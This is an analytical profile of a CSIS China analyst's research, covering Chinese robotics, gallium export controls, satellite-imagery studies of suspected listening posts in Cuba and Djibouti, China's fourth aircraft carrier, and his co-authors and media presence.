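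The main obstacle is training data. Chatbot developers could start with text from the internet, but no comparable store of physical movements exists, so robot makers have to collect their own data. A state-backed center in China encourages companies to pool theirs. Grant-Chapman and colleagues say, without giving figures, that Chinese firms already have a decisive lead in data from robots at work and that it will grow. A welding arm that makes the same movement all day probably produces little data that would help train a general-purpose robot, so the number of robots in China's factories is a poor measure of the lead.

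The authors expect four geopolitical effects:

- **Stronger Chinese manufacturing.** Automation lowers costs in advanced industries and also lets China keep low-value ones, such as textiles and furniture, that rising wages might have pushed abroad.
- **Foreign dependence on Chinese robots.** Factories elsewhere may have to buy them to stay competitive, and Chinese software and services would probably come with them.
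- **Fewer opportunities for poorer countries.** Cheap labor matters less when robots do the work. A Chinese-owned factory abroad with almost no local staff would also bring the host country few jobs or skills.
- **A harder revival for American industry.** None of the ten largest industrial robot companies has its headquarters in the United States, which buys most of its robots from Japan and Germany.

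The authors acknowledge that the first two conflict, because a company can export either robots or goods made by robots. In China's other priority industries, firms have usually filled the home market before selling abroad. The authors favor closer US cooperation with Japanese and European robot makers. Chinese robots would be cheaper, but they raise worries about cybersecurity and intellectual property, and building up a US industry would take too long to help in the near term.

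The discussion of the effect on poorer countries is the most original and most speculative part of the feature. Even China's highly automated factories still need some workers, and the authors think a fully automated factory abroad is several years away.

### Gallium

China is trying to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers in robotics. Other countries depend on China for gallium, because it produces 99 percent of the world's primary supply.

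Gallium is a metal that manufacturers combine with other elements to make semiconductors. Gallium nitride chips go into power equipment for data centers and electric vehicles, and into military radar and electronic warfare systems. The world uses less than a thousand metric tons of gallium a year, and a single battery of THAAD, an American missile defense system, needs about 77 kilograms.

Since 2023, China has required exporters to get a license and tell the government who will use the metal and for what. It initially approved most applications. In December 2024, the Commerce Ministry added a rule that officials would, by default, reject applications to sell to American users.

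Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, but the two governments described it differently. The White House said it meant the "de facto removal" of the controls China had imposed since 2023. The Chinese ministry suspended the December 2024 rule for one year and didn't mention the older licensing system. Chinese officials therefore no longer had to refuse sales to the United States automatically, but they could still withhold approval.

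That seems to be what happened, at least up to May 2026, when Trump visited China. *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, a commentary by Powers-Riggs, Hart and Funaiole (2026) published that week, sets out the evidence. The gallium price outside China reached a record $1,850 per kilogram in April 2026, more than triple its level at the start of 2025, while the price inside China held steady. China's exports of unwrought (raw) gallium fell 94 percent in 2025. Most of that year came before the truce, so the fall alone isn't evidence that the truce failed, but exports still hadn't recovered in 2026.

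Total American imports of unwrought gallium did rise significantly in 2025, but Powers-Riggs and colleagues reply that most of the metal came from countries such as Germany and Japan, which recycle gallium from chipmaking waste and don't mine or refine new supplies. Companies also ship gallium between their own plants in different countries, and customs officials count each crossing. Smuggling makes the data even less reliable, since some Chinese suppliers have reportedly labeled gallium as something else and sent it through third countries.

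The authors offer four possible reasons for the delay. Chinese officials may have a backlog of applications, or they may not want to supply the American military. Beijing may want to give its own chipmakers an advantage, or keep something to bargain with. The authors don't choose between these, but they note that a backlog becomes a less convincing explanation as time passes.

One of their own examples makes overwork an even less convincing explanation. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, reported that it had generally received permits for customers in Asia and Europe but none for gallium arsenide sales to the United States. Overworked officials would presumably delay permits for customers everywhere. The example fits military concerns or bargaining better, though those two motives would look much the same from outside.

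The United States can't do much about this quickly. New Pentagon-funded production won't be fully running before mid-2027, recycling still depends on metal that originally came from China, and stockpiling now could push prices higher. Powers-Riggs and colleagues recommend keeping gallium on the agenda in trade talks, which is modest but probably realistic.

### AI and the podcast

In his 2021 article on the Politburo, Hart noted that China's leaders had held a study session on AI. His co-written work since then covers what AI could do for robots and mentions AI as one of the industries that need gallium chips. The ChinaPower podcast has more about AI, but most of it comes from guests.

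Hart's involvement is clearest in the episode with Dan Wang about Wang's book *Breakneck: China's Quest to Engineer the Future*. CSIS names Hart and Henrietta Levin, of its Freeman Chair, as the hosts. The published summary covers the book and doesn't report Hart's opinions.

He may not have hosted the episodes that deal directly with AI, as CSIS doesn't name the host in its summaries of them. In March 2025, Jeffrey Ding, Hart's colleague in the Penn Project, discussed AI competition and a book about how the spread of new technologies through an economy affects a country's power. In *China's Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Open AI Strategy*, Ngor Luong, an analyst at a U.S. government commission on China, talked about the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI and the spread of Chinese open models abroad. Speaking in a personal capacity, Luong argued that China's open AI strategy strengthens its industry.

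Earlier guests discussed the military side. Ryan Fedasiuk found that U.S. export controls or sanctions covered only a small portion of the companies known to supply AI to the PLA. Gregory Allen said that China's military regards AI as fundamental to the country's economic and military power, and that the machines for making advanced chips were a central weakness. Their points relate to military-civil fusion but are not evidence of Hart's own views.

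In the items that CSIS groups under AI on the ChinaPower site, Hart says nothing about AI safety or how governments should regulate AI.

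## With whom does he work, and how does his work reach the public?

Hart rarely publishes alone. He writes about the PLA and Taiwan mostly with whoever is directing the China Power Project, and about ships, bases and listening posts mostly with a small CSIS team that works from satellite images. The team's 2026 investigations covered subjects including suspected listening posts in Cuba, China's base in Djibouti and a new aircraft carrier. Chinese officials responded to the Cuba and Djibouti investigations.

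### His co-authors

Bonnie Glaser ran the project when Hart joined it. She, Hart and Matthew Funaiole wrote the 2020 paper on China's defense budget and the 2021 article on the 2027 goal. Glaser left CSIS in 2021 for the German Marshall Fund, another policy institute in Washington.

Bonny Lin, not to be confused with Bonnie Glaser, now directs the project. She and Hart worked together on the quarantine and blockade reports, the expert surveys and the 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay on the risk of war.

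Hart has written with Funaiole under both directors. Funaiole is a senior fellow in the China Power Project and vice president of the iDeas Lab, which produces CSIS's digital features. Aidan Powers-Riggs, an associate fellow at the lab, worked with them on research on shipyards and gallium. Joseph Bermudez is CSIS's senior fellow for imagery analysis.

Funaiole is the first author and Hart the second on the Cuba, Djibouti and aircraft carrier investigations. Bermudez co-wrote the Cuba and carrier investigations but only supported the imagery analysis for Djibouti, on which Douglas Comstock was the fourth author. CSIS separately credits people for production, design and editing, but it doesn't say which author did what, so outsiders can't tell which judgments are Hart's.

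### Reading the antennas in Cuba

The Cuba investigation best shows how the team works, because the team has kept re-examining the same places for three years. The investigation began after Biden administration officials disclosed in 2023 that China had access to spy facilities on the island.

For CSIS's *China's Intelligence Footprint in Cuba*, the team assessed nearly a dozen sites that sources had linked to Chinese espionage. It kept four that had visible equipment for signals intelligence (intercepting radio and other electronic signals) and guard posts, fences or other signs of a secure facility. One of the four, at El Salao in eastern Cuba, was a new discovery. Funaiole, Powers-Riggs and colleagues, a group of seven that included Hart, searched 2,900 square kilometers of images in 2024 for a Chinese antenna field rumored to have existed since 1999. They didn't find it, but they found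 a large circular array under construction.

The shape matters because a ring of antennas can be used to find the direction of a radio signal. Each antenna picks up the same wave at a slightly different moment, and an operator can work out the direction by comparing the arrival times. Bearings from two such arrays cross at the transmitter. High-frequency radio bounces off the upper atmosphere, so a large array may be able to track signals from more than 3,000 miles away.

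The largest active site the team reviewed is at Bejucal, near Havana. CSIS's *At the Doorstep*, published in May 2025, used an image taken on April 16 of that year. Workers had removed six pole antennas from an existing field and were building a new circle of 19, about 175 meters across, with cable trenches running from each pole to a trailer in the middle. An older array nearby, whose antennas were no longer visible, had 16 in a circle 85 meters across. The authors inferred that the new array would replace the old one and probably locate distant signals more precisely.

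A year later the array was finished, with 32 antennas in two rings. In *New Activity at Possible Chinese Intelligence Facilities in Cuba* (June 2026), Funaiole, Hart, Bermudez and Powers-Riggs concluded that it "has very likely begun operations." That is a reasonable guess, but an antenna that only receives looks the same whether or not anyone is listening. They also thought the array could help Cuba, or its foreign partners, follow U.S. ships and aircraft in the Caribbean and along the southeastern U.S. coast.

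The argument so far rests on what anyone can see in the pictures, plus some knowledge of antennas, but the link to China rests on press reports, congressional testimony and statements by U.S. officials. In 2025 the team wrote that there was "no smoking gun" in public sources. In 2026 it again found no clear public proof of Chinese involvement, but judged that Bejucal was likely one of three sites in Cuba that U.S. officials say China operates. Those officials may well have secret evidence, but they also have a policy to defend, since a May 2026 executive order imposing new sanctions cited "foreign adversary facilities" in Cuba.

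The images offer one hint of a foreign user. Bejucal and Calabazar, another of the four sites, have equipment for monitoring space, and Cuba has no satellites or space program. China, which has historically lacked ground stations in North America, could want this equipment, but so could Russia, and the Soviet Union once ran its largest overseas listening post in Cuba. The new circular array is even weaker evidence of a foreign user, because Cuba already had a smaller one at Bejucal and the Soviets had operated one just outside the complex.

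El Salao shows how a forecast based on construction can go wrong. In 2024 the team expected the array there to become "a powerful tool" once it was working. To its credit, the team later reported plainly that work had largely stopped by April 2025 and grass was growing over the cleared ground. In May 2026 there were still no antennas, although someone had repaved an access road and moved it toward the center of the circle. Funaiole and Hart take the road as a sign that Cuba hasn't fully abandoned the site, but say Cuba may have another use in mind, because a paved road through the middle of a working array would be unusual.

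### The denials

Cuba and China both deny that China spies from the island. When a public radio interviewer asked about the 2025 findings, Cuba's deputy foreign minister, Carlos Fernández de Cossío, said that China was not building spy bases in Cuba and that the only foreign military base there was the American one at Guantanamo (Boise State Public Radio, 2025). *Díaz-Canel Denies Chinese Bases in Cuba Amid Satellite Imagery Controversy* (Marquez, 2026) reports that President Miguel Díaz-Canel also dismissed claims of Chinese or Russian bases when Sky News interviewed him in July 2026.

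The Chinese embassy in Havana responded to the June commentary within a week. It called the allegations baseless and described the United States as the world's leading surveillance power, according to *'A lie repeated 1,000 times is still a lie'* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The article gives no other explanation for the antennas.

Since 2024, the CSIS team has raised the possibility that Cuba runs every antenna itself and passes the results to Beijing. Neither a denial of Chinese bases nor a complaint about American spying rules this out.

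Some of the argument is also about a claim the team didn't make. The 2025 report described construction at a Cuban site with suspected Chinese ties, and the 2026 commentary has the word "possible" in its title. But Global Times wrote that CSIS had alleged that China was building intelligence facilities in Cuba, and the radio program told listeners that CSIS thought it "very likely" that Cuba was letting China build spy tools. Hart and his co-authors were careful, but seeing satellite photographs next to the word "China" will lead many people to the stronger conclusion.

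### Djibouti

China opened a naval support base in Djibouti, on the Horn of Africa, in 2017. It is still the only overseas military base that Beijing formally acknowledges. In *Extended Range*, published on September 17, 2026, Funaiole, Hart and colleagues identified two communications facilities that had appeared at opposite corners of the base since mid-2024.

The larger one has a control building, three 30-meter antennas for high-frequency radio, two smaller antennas for shorter-range radio, three mobile satellite dishes and four probable 5G towers. It also has a radome, a dome that protects and hides an antenna or radar, and the authors don't know what is inside. The other has two high-frequency antennas, a similar radome and a control building. Workers dug more cable trenches there in 2025, so more antennas may follow.

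The firmest conclusion is that the PLA can now communicate more reliably with its ships and aircraft in the region and with headquarters in China, which a base that far from home needs to do anyway. A less certain but more newsworthy conclusion is that the same equipment can intercept other people's signals. The American, French, Italian and Japanese bases in Djibouti are all less than ten miles away, and by July 2026 the United States had more than 20 warships supporting operations against Iran. Even if the PLA can't break their encryption, it could learn from where the signals originate, which frequencies they use and how often they are sent.

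The authors think the base's equipment would almost certainly support interception, but they rightly add that open-source methods "cannot confirm" whether any is taking place. They are a little less careful in their opening paragraph, where they write that the upgrades are "enabling" intelligence collection without adding that nobody has seen any.

Al-Monitor's *China's Djibouti base upgrades should boost its monitoring reach, report says* (2026), a Reuters story, led with the monitoring. On a Taiwanese news site, 程 (2026), in *中國升級吉布地軍事基地*, included the caveat that CSIS couldn't establish whether China was using the facilities to intercept communications. The same article reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, asked about the findings on September 18, said he was not aware of the specifics.

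### The fourth aircraft carrier

*A New Supercarrier Emerges* (Funaiole, Hart and colleagues, 2026) is a web page that the team keeps updating. They first published it on May 21 and last revised it on October 27. In it, they check rumors about the carrier, known as the Type 004, against commercial satellite images and other public information.

The ship under construction at Dalian, in northern China, is securely identified as an aircraft carrier. Prefabricated pieces of its hull appeared in a dry dock there in early 2025. By May 2026 they formed a hull about 286 meters long and 46 meters wide, according to *A New Supercarrier Emerges*, a summary of the CSIS work by a Mexican university's Observatorio Global UDLAP. The hull's shape ruled out a merchant ship and matched China's earlier carriers at the same stage of construction.

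To estimate a launch date, the authors compared the ship with its predecessor, the Fujian. In October 2026 the new carrier looked about as complete as the Fujian had in May 2021, roughly a year before that ship's launch. A similar pace would put the new carrier's launch in late 2027, though the authors warn that differences in size and design could change that date.

Overhead photographs are less helpful for determining how the ship is powered. The CSIS page lists propulsion among the details that remain unclear. Rahmat was more confident in *China begins construction of nuclear-powered aircraft carrier*, an article for the defense publisher Janes, where he pointed to two possible reactor containment vessels in images from 2025. 19FortyFive's *Move Over, Ford-Class* describes images from February 2026 that appear to show two shielded reactor compartments, and notes that China hasn't publicly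 confirmed a nuclear design. Two sets of images with the same feature make nuclear power likely, but this reading could be wrong because it depends on recognizing parts in an unfinished hull.

The page's discussion of what the ship means for the balance of power goes well beyond what the images show. It cites a 2025 Pentagon report that China aims to have nine carriers by 2035, six more than it has now. The authors say this would require building at least two carriers at a time, probably with the Jiangnan shipyard in Shanghai as the second site.

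Their own comparison with the Fujian makes the target of nine carriers look hard to reach. The Fujian entered service more than three years after its launch, so a ship launched in late 2027 might not join the fleet until about 2031. That would leave China around four years to bring five more into service. The authors also say such a fleet would let China "close" the numerical gap with the U.S. Navy's eleven carriers, but nine would only narrow it.

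### An article about food

In August 2026 Hart and Caitlin Welsh published "China's Hunger Games" in *Foreign Affairs*. The article is about food, which is well outside Hart's usual subjects. Welsh, the first author, directs CSIS's program on food and water security, so she presumably contributed the knowledge of agriculture and Hart that of Chinese strategy.

*China's Hunger Games* (2026), a Society Speaks discussion page built around the article, gives the article's subtitle as "How Beijing turned its food insecurity into geopolitical leverage." The idea is close to his gallium work, but with food China's leverage comes from buying. China can pressure gallium users because it sells nearly all of the metal, while farmers abroad lose income if China, a huge buyer of food, shops elsewhere.

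### In the news and on stage

By October 2026, CSIS listed 96 news items for Hart. The total includes articles he wrote himself, such as the one on food, so it isn't a count of interviews. Besides the *New York Times* story on flights near Taiwan, six articles published between February and May 2026 cite him:

| Date | Outlet | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| February 2 | *Business Insider* | Leadership problems in China's military |
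| March 31 | Bloomberg | The delayed summit between Trump and Xi |
| April 9 | *Politico* | Rebuilding U.S. weapons stocks after the war in the Middle East |
| April 15 | *New York Times* | The history of China's weapons transfers to Iran |
| May 8 | *New York Times* | How China sees the U.S. use of weapons in the Iran war |
| May 10 | *Los Angeles Times* | Taiwan's fears about what Trump might say in Beijing |

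CSIS lists the headlines but not his comments, so the list shows only what reporters ask him about. Three of the six headlines concern the Middle East, which was not a main subject of his earlier research. The war had made it a main subject for anyone who studies the PLA, because weapons the United States fires at Iran are not available for a war over Taiwan. *Politico* wrote in its headline that rebuilding weapons stocks would require China's cooperation, and a month later Hart and his colleagues published their commentary on gallium, which American missile defenses need.

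Reporters seem to turn to Funaiole rather than Hart for Hidden Reach's satellite investigations. Of the 12 most recent news items that CSIS lists for Hidden Reach, seven name Funaiole and none names Hart. Hart is an author of most of its recent reports, but in the press he more often comments generally on China's military and diplomacy.

He also co-hosts the ChinaPower podcast and is credited on episodes that CSIS released on the same days as the Cuba and gallium commentaries, under the same titles. He has appeared less on television, at least on C-SPAN, the American public affairs network. Its video library has one appearance, at a 2024 forum with State Department officials and former diplomats from South Korea and Japan.

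Hart sometimes moderates discussions, including a Penn Project webinar called "Rethinking Diplomacy and Deterrence," at which three fellows presented recommendations for U.S. policy toward China. The China and the World Program's *CWP alum on Penn Project on the Future of U.S.-China Relations lecture* (2026) lists them as Elsa Kania, Xiaoyu Pu and Neil Thomas. Pu, a political scientist at the University of Nevada, Reno, studies how China signals its status to other countries and serves on the editorial boards of two Chinese journals. All three speakers worked at American institutions, so the debate was mainly within the U.S. policy world.

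Hart's CSIS page also lists two October 2026 events, without giving his role. One was about Japan as a maritime power. The other was the institute's annual conference on Chinese power, which CSIS's *China's Power* (2026) describes as a series of discussions and debates open to audiences in person and online.
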